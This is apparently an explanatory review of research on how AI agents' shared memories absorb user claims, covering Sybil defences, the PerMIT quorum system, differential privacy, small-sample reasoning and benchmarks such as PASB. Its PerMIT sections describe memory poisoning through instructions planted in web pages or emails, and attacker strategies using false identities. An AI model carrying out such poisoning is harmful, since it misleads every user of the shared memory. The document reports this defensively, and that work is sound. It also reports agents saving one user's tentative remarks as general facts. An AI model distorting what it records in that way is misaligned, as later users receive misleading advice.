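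Charging for accounts, or requiring some work to open one, is simpler. Traupman mentions computational puzzles and CAPTCHAs, which websites use to tell people from software, as ways to stop automated registration. It is hard to deter attackers this way without also deterring honest users. If an account costs a dollar and the quorum is ten, an attacker can create a false shared belief for ten dollars. If the same ten accounts support a hundred false claims, each claim costs ten cents. An honest user with one correction pays the full dollar for it, and a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. A payment also usually identifies the payer. A computational puzzle doesn't, but it favours whoever has the most computing power, as Douceur's first result predicts.

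Proof of personhood addresses the problem most directly, by checking that each account belongs to a person who has no other account. The check may use an official document, a meeting, or a body scan. Douceur noted that establishing identity online generally depends on some direct contact in the physical world. Such checks exclude people who lack documents or live far from an enrolment office, and whoever runs them may hold very sensitive data. Cryptography can reduce the privacy risk by giving each person a different permanent pseudonym for each service. The assistant's developer could then tell that two reports came from the same person without learning who that person was, although it could still link everything they reported. People can also sell or lend their proof, so an attacker could still get a false account by paying what a willing stranger charges.

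A developer could limit these burdens by requiring a proof or a record only for reports that count towards a shared belief. Anyone could still use an unverified account to ask questions and correct the assistant for themselves, and an unverified report could still prompt the assistant to call the museum.

### How PerMIT uses a quorum

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, assume that some outside system limits the number of false identities, and calculate how much safety a quorum then provides. PerMIT is a memory system for AI agents, designed mainly to stop an attacker from hiding an instruction in a web page or email that an agent saves and later obeys. The agent can't read outside material until a person or a language model approves it at a gate, which displays the exact text, its source and its intended use.

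For memory shared by a community, Jiang and colleagues turn these approvals into endorsements. A user who has approved a note can agree to publish it. When another user's agent tries to use the note, that user or their model sees the same text and accepts or rejects it. Accepting it endorses only that exact text, for one tool such as sending email. Changing a single word creates a new entry with no endorsements. Each identity can endorse an entry once, and the endorsements must come from more than one group of users. If the entry has N endorsements by the end of a waiting period, everyone can use it with that tool without a further check.

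A single rejection interrupts this process. The entry then carries a warning, though people can still use it if they approve it for themselves. The next people who want to use it form a panel, which has up to 31 members in the main settings. Twenty acceptances clear the entry and twelve rejections remove it, so a full panel always produces exactly one of these results. Nobody who has already judged the text can sit on the panel, so the attacker can't reuse people the text has already fooled.

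If rejections had no effect, an entry would reach a quorum more easily as more people reviewed it. If 40% of honest reviewers would accept a bad entry and the attacker needs eight of them, showing it to about twenty will usually be enough. In simulations without the dispute process, bad entries became almost certain to succeed as more people saw them. Under PerMIT, one rejection sends an entry to the panel, so the attacker must either avoid any rejections or win over the panel.

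The chance of getting through without a rejection has a simple upper limit. Suppose each honest reviewer catches a bad entry with probability at least q, and the attacker controls f identities, all of which endorse it. The entry then needs N − f honest endorsements, and the probability that this many honest reviewers all miss the problem is at most

(1 − q)^(N − f)

| False identities (f) | N = 10, q = 0.5 | N = 14, q = 0.5 | N = 10, q = 0.8 |
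|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.00001% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 25% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 10 | 100% | 6% | 100% |

Each false identity means an entry needs one fewer honest reviewer. Once the attacker has N of them, no honest person has to see the entry, so better reviewers make no difference. The theorem therefore requires N to be greater than f, the total number of identities the attacker ever controls, even if they are active years apart. PerMIT shows how much a solution to the Sybil problem would help, but doesn't provide one.

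Jiang and colleagues also prove that a community can become safer as it grows without giving each user more to check. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the number of false identities grow much more slowly than the number of users. In their example, the number of false identities is the natural logarithm of the number of users, or about 14 in a community of a million. Where accounts are free, one person with a script could exceed that in minutes. The computer-checked proofs in *PerMIT* cover only the gate for a single user, while the results about communities have ordinary written proofs.

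### Reviewer quality and quorum size

The probability that a panel wrongly clears a bad entry adds a second term to the bound. In the main settings, N is 10, q is 0.6, and the attacker has two identities, one of which can sit on the panel. The chance of avoiding any rejection is then at most 0.07%, and the chance of winning over the panel is at most 0.83%, for a total of about 0.9%. The panel term doesn't depend on N, so the bound stays above 0.8% however large the quorum is. Reviewer quality has a much larger effect. With the other settings unchanged, the bound is about 10% if q falls to 0.5 and about 0.02% if q rises to 0.7.

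Raising the quorum still helps when it is very small. In a simulated community of 120 users, raising N from 3 to 14 made the bound 58 times lower and required only 0.64 more approvals per user. The figures match a setting in which ordinary reviewers catch 40% of bad entries and the attacker has two identities. With N = 3, a single honest mistake is enough, and the bound is about 61%. With N = 14, twelve honest reviewers must all make the mistake, and the bound falls to about 1%, most of which comes from the panel. Going beyond 14 would gain very little. Sharing also required 2.36 fewer approvals per user, or 38% fewer, than if everyone had checked alone.

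Jiang and colleagues ran five billion simulated attempts to get a bad entry accepted, using nine strategies. These included disputing one's own entry in the hope that a panel would clear it, and adjusting the attack after each reviewer's response. None exceeded the bound, even though an attacker who adapted to responses did far better than one who showed the entry to a fixed number of people. This is good evidence that the rules work as the proof describes.

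Correlated mistakes do more damage than the formula first suggests. Suppose one bad entry in ten is so plausible that every reviewer accepts it, and each reviewer catches the others two-thirds of the time, so that a reviewer catches 60% of bad entries on average. The chance that eight honest reviewers all accept a bad entry is then 10%, compared with 0.07% if every entry were equally easy to catch. The bound still holds only because Jiang and colleagues define q as the chance of catching an entry after all earlier reviewers have missed it. For the plausible entries that chance is zero, so the bound offers no protection.

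In their simulations, more correlation between reviewers raised both the risk of accepting bad entries and the risk of removing good ones. They recommend drawing reviewers from varied models and users. Kohli's results suggest that choosing models from different companies won't be enough.

### Communities of up to 90 agents

Jiang and colleagues also let AI agents build shared memories without human involvement. The agents practised a simulated telephone company's technical support tasks, wrote down what they had learned, and reviewed one another's notes. Communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents each used a single model, with N fixed at 10. New agents then tried 24 other tasks twice each, with and without the notes. The scores below come from the communities of 90 and show how much of the tasks the new agents completed, from 0 to 1.

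| Model | No shared notes | Notes accepted by PerMIT | All notes, without PerMIT's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Across all four community sizes, PerMIT's notes raised the average score by 0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.11 for Kimi K2.5. GLM-5 gained 0.005, too little to distinguish from chance, because it already completed nearly everything. In a similar experiment with banking tasks, none of the three models improved measurably. The agents could already look up most of what they needed in the bank's documents, whereas the support tasks depended on what agents learned through trial and error. By the same logic, an assistant has more to gain from a user who reports that a museum was locked during its published hours than from one who repeats those hours.

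The agents did best with all the notes, including those that PerMIT had not promoted. The filter kept 48 of 71 notes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 45 of 70 for GLM-5, so it may have held back useful advice. However, Jiang and colleagues didn't design this comparison as a controlled test of the filter. It also involved no attacks, so it doesn't show how much harm the filter would prevent if some agents were dishonest.

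The security test used twelve entries containing planted instructions, and none gained enough endorsements to become available to everyone. Twelve attempts are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If one attack in ten worked, there would still be a 28% chance that all twelve failed. Each model was also run only once at each community size, and a community of twelve couldn't supply the twenty acceptances needed to clear a disputed entry.

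### What simulated reviewers cannot show

In the five billion simulated attempts, each reviewer was a random draw with a chosen probability q of catching a bad entry. The simulations can check the consequences of q = 0.6, but they can't show whether real people or models catch 60% of the lies they see. Jiang and colleagues recommend measuring this by planting known false entries among real ones. Even then, the average catch rate would be too optimistic a value for q, because an attacker can choose whom to approach. The q in the proof has to hold for the most easily fooled reviewers the attacker can reach.

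The value of q should also vary greatly with the kind of claim. A careful reader may well notice an instruction to forward saved files to a strange address. But if a note falsely says that a museum is closed on Mondays, a reader who has never been there can only say that it looks reasonable. Ten such endorsements shouldn't be counted as ten reports from visitors. In PerMIT, *trusted* means that somebody authorised a piece of text, and authorised text can still be false.

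A fair panel can also approve an entry that harms someone else. Members judge the text when they want to use it with their own tool, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that text that is harmless with one tool may be dangerous with another. Similarly, thirty visitors could sincerely approve advice to enter the museum by the north steps, and that advice could still strand the next visitor, who uses a wheelchair. Recording the scope of each endorsement would limit this problem, provided the panel represents the people within that scope.

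Keeping good entries also requires competent reviewers. The simulations assumed that honest reviewers accept 90% of good entries. In *PerMIT*'s main security tests, models checking their own agents' material accepted 86% to 91% of harmless items. Two much smaller models accepted 68% to 92%, depending on the agent they were checking. A full panel with one attacker will wrongly remove a disputed good entry about once in ten thousand cases if the other members accept 90% of good entries, but about a third of the time if they accept 68%.

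### Capping one person's influence with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit how much any one person can change a result. Researchers developed it to conceal whether a particular person's data were in a dataset, but the same limit restrains liars, and it works without anyone having to identify them. A procedure is differentially private at level ε if, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and for any possible set of results,

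probability with that person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without them

The same inequality must hold with the two datasets exchanged. Procedures achieve this by limiting each person's contribution and adding random noise. Suppose an assistant would adopt a false belief with probability 0.1% if nobody reported it. With ε = 0.1, one person's report can raise that probability only to 0.11%. This limit is useful even without false accounts, because researchers have changed a model's behaviour using one user's votes.

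If the developer applies the cap to each account, someone with k accounts has a cap of kε instead of ε. Ten accounts could raise the probability in the example to 0.27%, and fifty could raise it to 15%. The guarantee is even weaker if it applies to each message, because one account can send many. Differential privacy therefore limits a person's influence only if something else has linked that person's accounts.

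The cap also limits the influence of people who are telling the truth. With ε = 0.1, an assistant that starts with a 0.1% chance of adopting a true belief can't reach 95% until more than 80 people have reported it. The Bayesian calculation for the museum required only three or four reports. With ε = 1, nine reports could be enough, even if one person owned all nine accounts. Such a cap works better for patterns that thousands of people can confirm than for a closure that only a few visitors have seen.

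Small groups lose more accuracy because the amount of noise doesn't shrink with the group. Suppose a developer wants to publish how many members of a group prefer tables. With ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people. That is an error of 0.14 percentage points in a group of 10,000, but 71 percentage points in a group of 20 screen-reader users, which makes the result worthless.

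*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) reports a similar effect in neural networks. Private training limits how far each example can change the model and adds noise to the combined change. This reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups and widened existing gaps. For example, a model that classified faces by gender became much less accurate on black faces than on white ones. Unusual examples often call for larger changes to the model, so the limit reduces their influence more, and a small group has fewer examples to outweigh the noise.

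Later work suggests that developers can reduce this unfairness. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova et al., 2023) traced much of it to the way the limit changes the direction of the model's overall adjustment, and proposed a method that avoids this change. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada and colleagues (2023) started with models already trained on large public image collections, and used private training only to adapt them. Their medical image classifiers showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than classifiers trained without privacy. This approach should help an assistant when its earlier training already covers a small group's needs. It will help much less with something that only the group's members can report, such as a screen reader that stopped handling tables after last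 week's update.

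## How people and language models judge small samples in experiments

The calculations so far assume that somebody does the arithmetic correctly, but a person or a language model often decides by impression whether a few reports are enough. Psychologists have studied such impressions for more than fifty years, mostly with questions about coin tosses and births, because the right answers can be calculated from probability theory and compared with people's judgments.

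### The law of small numbers

In a study published in 1971, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave colleagues at professional meetings a questionnaire about an experiment on 20 people that had produced a statistically significant result (z = 2.23). They asked how likely a further group of 10 was to produce a significant result by itself. The median answer was about 85%. A reasonable answer is 48%, and only nine of the 84 psychologists gave a figure between 40% and 60%.

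For an effect of a given size, z grows with the square root of the number of people. If the effect is as large as the first experiment suggested, ten people, half as many as before, should give a z of about 2.23/√2, or 1.58. The test requires 1.64, so the second group should fail slightly more often than it succeeds. Tversky and Kahneman called the psychologists' mistake a belief in the law of small numbers. According to the law of large numbers, a large random sample will probably resemble the population it came from, and the psychologists expected the same of a small one.

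The 1971 article is thin evidence by itself. Peer Community In, which reviews research plans, called it "shockingly sparse" on method when recommending a plan to repeat and extend the study. Later work supports the general point. In two experiments that paid participants for accuracy, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin found that people expect short runs of coin flips to be more evenly balanced than they are. But the mistake is far from universal. In *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, Benjamin describes a survey in which a representative sample of Germans gave the chance of heads after a particular run of eight flips that ended in three heads. Of those surveyed, 60% correctly answered 50%, while 21% thought heads had become less likely and 9% thought it had become more likely.

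### The two hospitals

Kahneman and Tversky introduced the best-known problem of this kind in *Subjective Probability* (1972). A town has a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15. Over a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. Which hospital records more such days? In Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty*, 53 of 95 students thought the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals.

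The right answer is the small hospital. It passes 60% on days when at least 10 of its 15 babies are boys. If boys and girls are equally likely, the probability of exactly k boys among n babies is C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k babies out of n. Adding the probabilities for 10 through 15 boys gives 4,944/32,768, or 15.1%. The large hospital needs at least 28 boys out of 45, which has a probability of 6.8%. Over a year, the small hospital would have about 55 such days and the large one about 25.

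An assistant's developer faces the same problem when looking for unpopular answers. Suppose 1,000 answers have 15 votes each, another 1,000 have 45 votes each, and users are really split evenly on all of them. About 151 answers in the first group will have more than 60% thumbs-down, but only about 68 in the second. A developer who starts with the worst-rated answers will mostly change ones that few people have rated.

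People have some feeling for sample size. Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder found that from the age of 11 or 12, children understand that a large number of balls dropped into a box with two slots will probably divide more evenly than a small number. The hospital problem is harder because it involves the spread of hundreds of daily results, so someone who trusts a survey of a thousand people over a survey of ten can still get it wrong.

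### How strong the evidence looks and how much there is

Dale Griffin and Tversky proposed in 1992 that people give too much attention to how extreme evidence looks (its strength) and too little to how much of it there is (its weight). An early draft of their paper is in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990). In one experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They looked at twelve sets of results and judged how likely the coin was to favour heads. A $20 prize was offered to whoever came closest to the correct values.

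The correct odds are (3/2)^(h − t), where h is the number of heads and t the number of tails. Only the difference between the two matters. Four of the sets had five more heads than tails, so the correct answer was the same for all four:

| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

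Across all twelve sets, the proportion of heads affected the students' answers nearly six times as much as the number of spins, although the two should have counted equally. People who review claims for an assistant may well do the same, accepting a claim that five users support and nobody disputes but hesitating over one with 19 supporters and 14 opponents, even when the two sets of reports are equally good evidence.

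The students' larger errors were on the cautious side. They overrated the small samples by at most eight percentage points, but underrated the sample of 33 by 28 points. Benjamin reviewed the later experiments and concluded that people usually infer too little from evidence, even when the sample is small. This suggests that a human reviewer might often promote a well-supported claim too late.

Reviewers could still promote improbable claims too early, because people also neglect what they knew beforehand. In another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, 40 students learned how likely each coin was to favour heads before seeing it spun. When the initial probability was 10%, seven heads in ten spins should have raised it to 36%, but the median answer was 60%. In the museum example, one report should raise the probability of a Monday closure only to 17%, but a reviewer who ignored the published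 hours would put it at 91%.

A reviewer also has to ask how well the evidence fits the alternative, which the students hardly considered. In a third experiment, 50 students judged whether a coin that had landed heads ten times out of twelve was of a type that favours heads 60% of the time. If the only other type was a fair coin, the correct probability was 80%, and the median answer was 85%. If the other type landed tails three times out of four, the correct probability rose to 99.9%, but the median answer rose only to 90%. An angry message about a locked door fits a Monday closure perfectly, but the reviewer also needs to know how often such messages come from people who went to the wrong entrance.

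An assistant can't safely replace this work by relying on how confident users say they are. When 111 students predicted public events such as football results, they were 77% confident on average and right 62% of the time. A comparable group of 60 predicted which statements they would choose in an opinion poll a couple of months later, and were 81% confident but right 87% of the time. This gives an assistant some reason to discount "I'm fairly sure" when users are talking about the world, but not when they are talking about themselves.

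### When one case is enough

A small sample can be a sensible basis for a general belief if the cases vary little. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, asked students to imagine exploring a remote island and finding one, three or twenty examples of something new. Students expected nearly all samples of an unknown element to conduct electricity after one sample had done so, but they did not conclude that most islanders were obese after meeting one who was. They had apparently considered how much elements and body weights vary. A reviewer who applied the same minimum sample size to both cases would judge them less well than the students did.

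Suppose the share of a group with some trait is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If one member turns out to have the trait, the probability that the next one does is 67%. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that either all the members have the trait or none do, and a 10% chance that the share could be anything, as before. If one member has the trait, the probability that the next one does is then 97%.

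A museum's opening hours resemble a group whose members are probably all alike, so additional reports mainly protect against a mistaken or dishonest visitor. People's preferences about tables vary much more. An assistant that requires the same number of reports for both will probably require too many for opening hours and too few for tables.

### Language models and the hospital problem

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave the hospital problem to three chatbots. GPT-4 correctly chose the small hospital, while the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and Google's Bard chose the large one. Those systems are now outdated, and the test was weak even then. The instructions told each model to imagine being a human without reference materials, so a wrong answer could have been an accurate imitation of a typical person. Textbooks have also repeated the problem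 for decades, so GPT-4 could have memorized the answer.

Rewording the question partly avoids this problem. A researcher could replace births with votes on an assistant's answers, and also ask a question whose answer is the larger sample. One example is which hospital has more days when 40% to 60% of the babies, inclusive, are boys. The large hospital does, with 86% of days compared with 70% at the small one, so a model that had only learned to answer "the small hospital" would get it wrong.

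A model that passes even that test may still write a general rule after hearing about one case. It may calculate correctly when it recognizes a probability problem, but not recognize one when nobody mentions samples. Tests that require the model to summarize or save information are closer to how an assistant uses what people tell it.

### Summaries that go further than the study

A medical study usually reports what happened to particular patients over a particular period. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether language models keep those limits when they summarize a study. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. A conclusion counted as generalized if it described a whole category without saying how many of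 its members it applied to, used the present tense, or recommended an action. One study in the set found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients.

Only 20% of the medical abstracts themselves had generalized conclusions. Most models' summaries of them had many more, and for some models the figure went up when the prompt told them not to introduce inaccuracies:

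| Model | Generalized conclusions after a plain request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the full articles by several GPT models and DeepSeek with ones that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how likely they were to contain a generalized conclusion, but the odds of one were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, so a press office might have done no better than the models.

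Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a conclusion went beyond the source, not whether the broader conclusion was justified. Their measure also seems to depend heavily on tense. In all eight conditions with the older models, the number of summaries they counted as going beyond the abstract equals the number that switched from the past tense to the present. Much of the measured bias may therefore come from changing "reduced" to "reduces", which many readers would forgive in a summary of a large trial.

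The same change is harder to justify with testimony. A user who says "The museum was closed on Monday" is describing one visit, and an assistant that saves this as "The museum is closed on Mondays" turns it into advice for every visitor. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compared laypeople, scientists and language models, and found that they interpret unquantified general statements like this differently. An assistant that saves one therefore can't rely on the next reader, human or model, to supply the missing limits.

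Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible, because raters may prefer confident answers that apply widely, but they did not test this. They collected the last of their summaries in March 2025, so the percentages may not apply to the assistants of late 2026. The large differences between models of the same period show that summarizing doesn't have to produce this kind of overstatement.

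### What agents write down after a user makes a claim

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, directly tested how a user's claims pass from conversation into an agent's memory. They ran the 1,600 tasks in their benchmark, PASB, with sixteen models in each of two personal-agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user makes a questionable claim during a five-turn chat, and the agent may save notes. The agent then answers three neutral questions in a new chat, where it can see its notes but not the earlier conversation.

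In one task, a user who runs a decluttering business insists that throwing things away is never right and calls the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records this as the user's preferred method. When the user later asks for a guide for new clients and doesn't mention the method, the agent writes one that tells clients to catalogue every item. The note accurately recorded one person's belief, but the agent used it to advise other people.

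The benchmark looks for three changes that can happen between a user's remark and its later use, and invented examples make them easier to tell apart:

- The agent raises the claim's status. A user says, "I might skip the audio guide this time", and the agent saves "Doesn't use audio guides".
- The agent drops the source. A user says, "My neighbour told me the café only takes cash", and the agent saves "The café only takes cash".
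- The agent widens the scope. A user says the café was too noisy for their hearing aid on Saturday, and the agent later warns somebody planning a Wednesday visit that it is too loud for conversation.

In 38.8% of runs, the saved notes presented the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a reusable procedure, and in 25.0% they dropped the source or the user's uncertainty. Mao and colleagues measured how the claim's scope widened only in the later answers. The share of runs with at least one clearly overextended answer ranged from about 8% for the best combinations of model and program to 68% for the worst.

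The figure of 38.8% probably overstates how often agents exceeded what users had told them. In a quarter of the tasks, the user offered the claim as a method for future use, but the scoring still counted it towards the figure if the agent saved it as a procedure. A language model assigned the labels used in this scoring. Mao and colleagues compared a model's scores for the later answers with human judgements on 50 tasks, and the two were within one point on a five-point scale 88% of the time.

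The way a user phrased a claim had a large effect on whether the agent saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that users presented as notes they had written, but only 23% of the same claims when users presented them as passing opinions. OpenClaw saved 77% of the claims presented as procedures and 7% of those presented as opinions. Saving fewer passing opinions is reasonable, but the claims were no better supported when they were phrased as notes or procedures. Someone could therefore make an agent more likely to save a false belief by writing it as a checklist.

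Agents that had saved a claim also tended to give worse answers later. Mao and colleagues averaged the rates of four kinds of failure, such as siding with the claim or treating it as fact. The average was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. Part of this difference may be because an agent that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to repeat it, but the gap was still 28 points between runs of the same task. When the later questions were about a different subject, the rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without.

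Newer models did much better. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. The newest models in the four families that Mao and colleagues tracked challenged the user more often and saved fewer claims. But they failed 40.8% of the time when they saved a claim, compared with 16.8% when they didn't. Better judgement in conversation had reduced the number of bad notes more than the damage from each one.

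Mao and colleagues tested several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. A strong instruction not to save the claim cut the share of runs in which Hermes-Agent saved it from 22.8% to 14.2%. It also cut the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the level without any saved claim. When the user retracted the claim in conversation, the failure rate on related questions fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered it to 30.3%, and telling the agent to treat every note as unverified lowered it to 27.8%. After two requests to correct or delete the note, about three-quarters of the saved claims remained in some form, so developers can't rely on the agent to delete a claim.

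### Leaving the count to ordinary software

In these experiments, one model handled every step. The agents in PASB judged the claim, worded the note and later decided how far to rely on it, all for a single user. A developer could instead store each user's exact words with the speaker and date, and have ordinary software count the independent reports and compare the odds with a threshold. The model would then not have to judge by impression whether three reports are enough, or compress a report into one sentence. A model that writes "is effective" in a summary might still answer correctly if it had to fill in a form with the number of patients and how long they took part.

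The software would still depend on the model to read each report. Suppose three visitors independently say they think the museum is shut on Mondays now, and each hesitant remark has a likelihood ratio of only 3. The odds of a closure are then 27 to 49, or 36%. If the model records the remarks as firm statements, and the software gives each a ratio of 10, the result is 95%, just above the threshold of 20 to 1 for announcing the closure to everyone. The software would then announce a claim that is more likely false than true, even though its arithmetic is correct. Further visitors wouldn't cancel out the mistake, because the model would misread their reports in the same way.

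A developer can't determine from the summaries or PASB how often this would happen. Measuring it would require a test in which the model fills in separate fields for what the user saw, how sure they were, who told them and when it applied. The researcher would need to know the right entries in advance and include many reports that are hesitant, second-hand or true of only one day.

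## Experiments on sharing memory between honest users

A user can reasonably ask an assistant to round hospital costs to the nearest dollar, but the request causes an error if the assistant later rounds the figures for a colleague who needs the cents. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this unintentional cross-user contamination, which happens when information that was valid for one user stays in a shared memory and makes the assistant's work worse for another.

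Yang and colleagues tested two agents built on GPT-4o. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about hospital records by writing database code. It saves each question with its solution and uses the saved solutions as examples for similar questions. They ran it on two sets of patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second agent works in a simulated Slack workspace and sees everyone's past conversations with it.

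Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the person who asked for them, and paired each with up to three later tasks from other users. They kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention in its memory, then ran each pair three times with the convention there. They divided the conventions into three types:

- **Semantic** conventions change what a word means. One user wants microbiology cultures to count as lab tests. A later user who asks for the five most frequent lab tests gets a list that includes cultures.
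- **Transformation** conventions change the form of a result. One user wants a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". A later user asks how many visits another patient made, and the agent answers "nonzero" instead of 1.
- **Procedural** conventions change how the agent does a task. One Slack user agrees to leave out messages with links when counting activity, because they are usually automated. The agent then leaves them out of another user's ranking by total messages.

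The table gives the share of later runs that each type contaminated, and the overall share before and after a cleaning step.

| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall | Overall after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% | 69% | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| eICU | 89% | 67% | 64% | 71% | 33% |
| Slack | 83% | 20% | 67% | 57% | 6% |

These figures do not estimate how often contamination would happen in a working office. Yang and colleagues chose later tasks that resembled the earlier requests, and EHRAgent retrieved four entries from a memory of five, so it was almost certain to see the misleading one. A memory with thousands of entries would return any one of them less often, but it would also contain many more conventions. The Slack results come from nine conventions, and some of the contamination was mild, such as an unwanted "Action item" at the end of a summary.

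The hospital errors were more serious because users had little chance of noticing them. On eICU, the agent gave a wrong answer in 98% of the failures and no answer in the other 2%.

### Why cleaning the text leaves the code

In the cleaning step, a language model rewrites each interaction before the agent saves it. The model keeps the main task and removes personal details such as definitions, formats and ways of working. If it can't separate the two, the agent saves nothing. This worked well in Slack, where the memory held only conversation, but much less well for EHRAgent, which also stored code.

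One user asked EHRAgent how much a patient's breathing rate had changed between the first and last readings, and said that only the size of the change mattered. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaning step removed the remark about size but did not change the code. When a later user asked the same question without that remark, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1. The code was also wrong for the first user, since the highest and lowest readings need not be the first and last. The shared memory therefore passed on a programming error as well as a preference, and removing the remark from the question made the code look suitable for everyone.

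A program could find and delete a rounding rule, which often sits in a single function call, but a rule about what to count can shape the whole query. On MIMIC-III, cleaning reduced procedural contamination only from 44% to 41%. Yang and colleagues suggest storing the user, task and scope with each entry, and writing new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old code. They measured only the harm from sharing, so an agent that saved nothing would have scored perfectly, and it is unknown how much useful information the cleaning removed.

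Procedures that agents write in plain language can have the same problem. *FedSkillGit* (2026) notes that even if the raw records of an agent's work stay private, a procedure drawn from them can contain details of one client's operations or systems.

### Sharing a procedure without the preference

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built a memory system called ShareMem that stores procedures and preferences separately. Users share the procedures, which describe how to do a task and what preferences to look up. The preferences stay in each user's own memory.

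Suppose Ana wants every function name in her code to include "chx", while Ben wants his to end in "_y". After working for Ana, an agent could save a procedure for looking up the user's rule for function names, writing the function, and checking the name against the rule. This procedure would also help Ben, even though Ana's "chx" rule would not. When Ben asks for a function that finds the greatest common divisor, his agent can follow the shared procedure, find his rule and call the function "gcd_y".

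The names and the procedure are invented, but the two naming rules come from one of Hu and colleagues' tests. In that test, the agent could also read other users' preferences, and it named the function "fn_gcd_chx" even though the system had labelled the "chx" rule as someone else's.

ShareMem updates its procedures in three steps:

1. After a session, a language model retrieves up to five related procedures from that user's own store.
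2. The model adds, replaces or removes a procedure, or leaves the store unchanged. Its instructions tell it to replace the user's particular values with blanks, such as "{naming rule}".
3. If the model changed anything, it compares each change with up to five related procedures in the shared store, and decides separately whether to change that store too.

Before a task, the agent receives up to five procedures in total from the user's own store and the shared store. If the task involves preferences, the agent also receives up to ten of the user's preferences and can search for more as it works. The system limits this search to that user's preferences, so the agent can't look up a colleague's by mistake.

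ShareMem doesn't require a minimum number of users to support a change, so one person's session can alter what everyone's agent reads. The main safeguard is the instruction to leave out personal values. Hu and colleagues did not report how often such values ended up in shared procedures, and EHRAgent's stored code is a reason to measure this.

Having the model revise the shared store also kept it small. For one group of twenty simulated programmers, the store ended up with a single procedure. A version that could only add to the store accumulated 493 entries and scored three points lower.

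### What sharing added

Hu and colleagues tested ShareMem with four language models on three benchmarks. Mind2Web consists of tasks on recorded pages from real websites, and they divided these tasks among 20 simulated users. VitaBench 2.0 simulates 56 users who want help with deliveries, local services and travel. MemoryCode tests whether an agent follows coding instructions from earlier sessions, and some of those instructions have since changed.

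The experiments compared five memory conditions. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over the four models. They measure correct steps on Mind2Web, completed tasks on VitaBench and compliance with the user's coding rules on MemoryCode. Mind2Web has no personal preferences, so two of the conditions don't apply to it.

| Condition | What the agent can read | Mind2Web | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
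|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No long-term memory | 36.0 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Preferences only | The user's preferences | – | 22.0 | 64.6 |
| Local | The user's preferences and procedures | 43.3 | 22.4 | 67.3 |
| Share-all | Everyone's preferences and procedures | – | 22.8 | 64.4 |
| ShareMem | The user's preferences and everyone's procedures | 46.5 | 24.2 | 68.6 |

ShareMem scored higher than Local on all three measures with every model, but the gains were small, ranging from 2.4 to 4.1 points on Mind2Web, 1.3 to 2.5 on VitaBench, and 0.2 to 2.9 on MemoryCode. Remembering a user's own preferences made a much larger difference, about 15 points on VitaBench and 63 on MemoryCode. Personal memory is therefore the better choice for a developer who can build only one kind.

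To avoid mixing people up, Share-all reserved at least seven of the ten preference slots for the current user when enough entries were available, labelled the others by source, and told the agent to treat them only as hints. Its average score was still lower than ShareMem's with every model. On MemoryCode, three of the four models did worse with Share-all than with the user's preferences alone.

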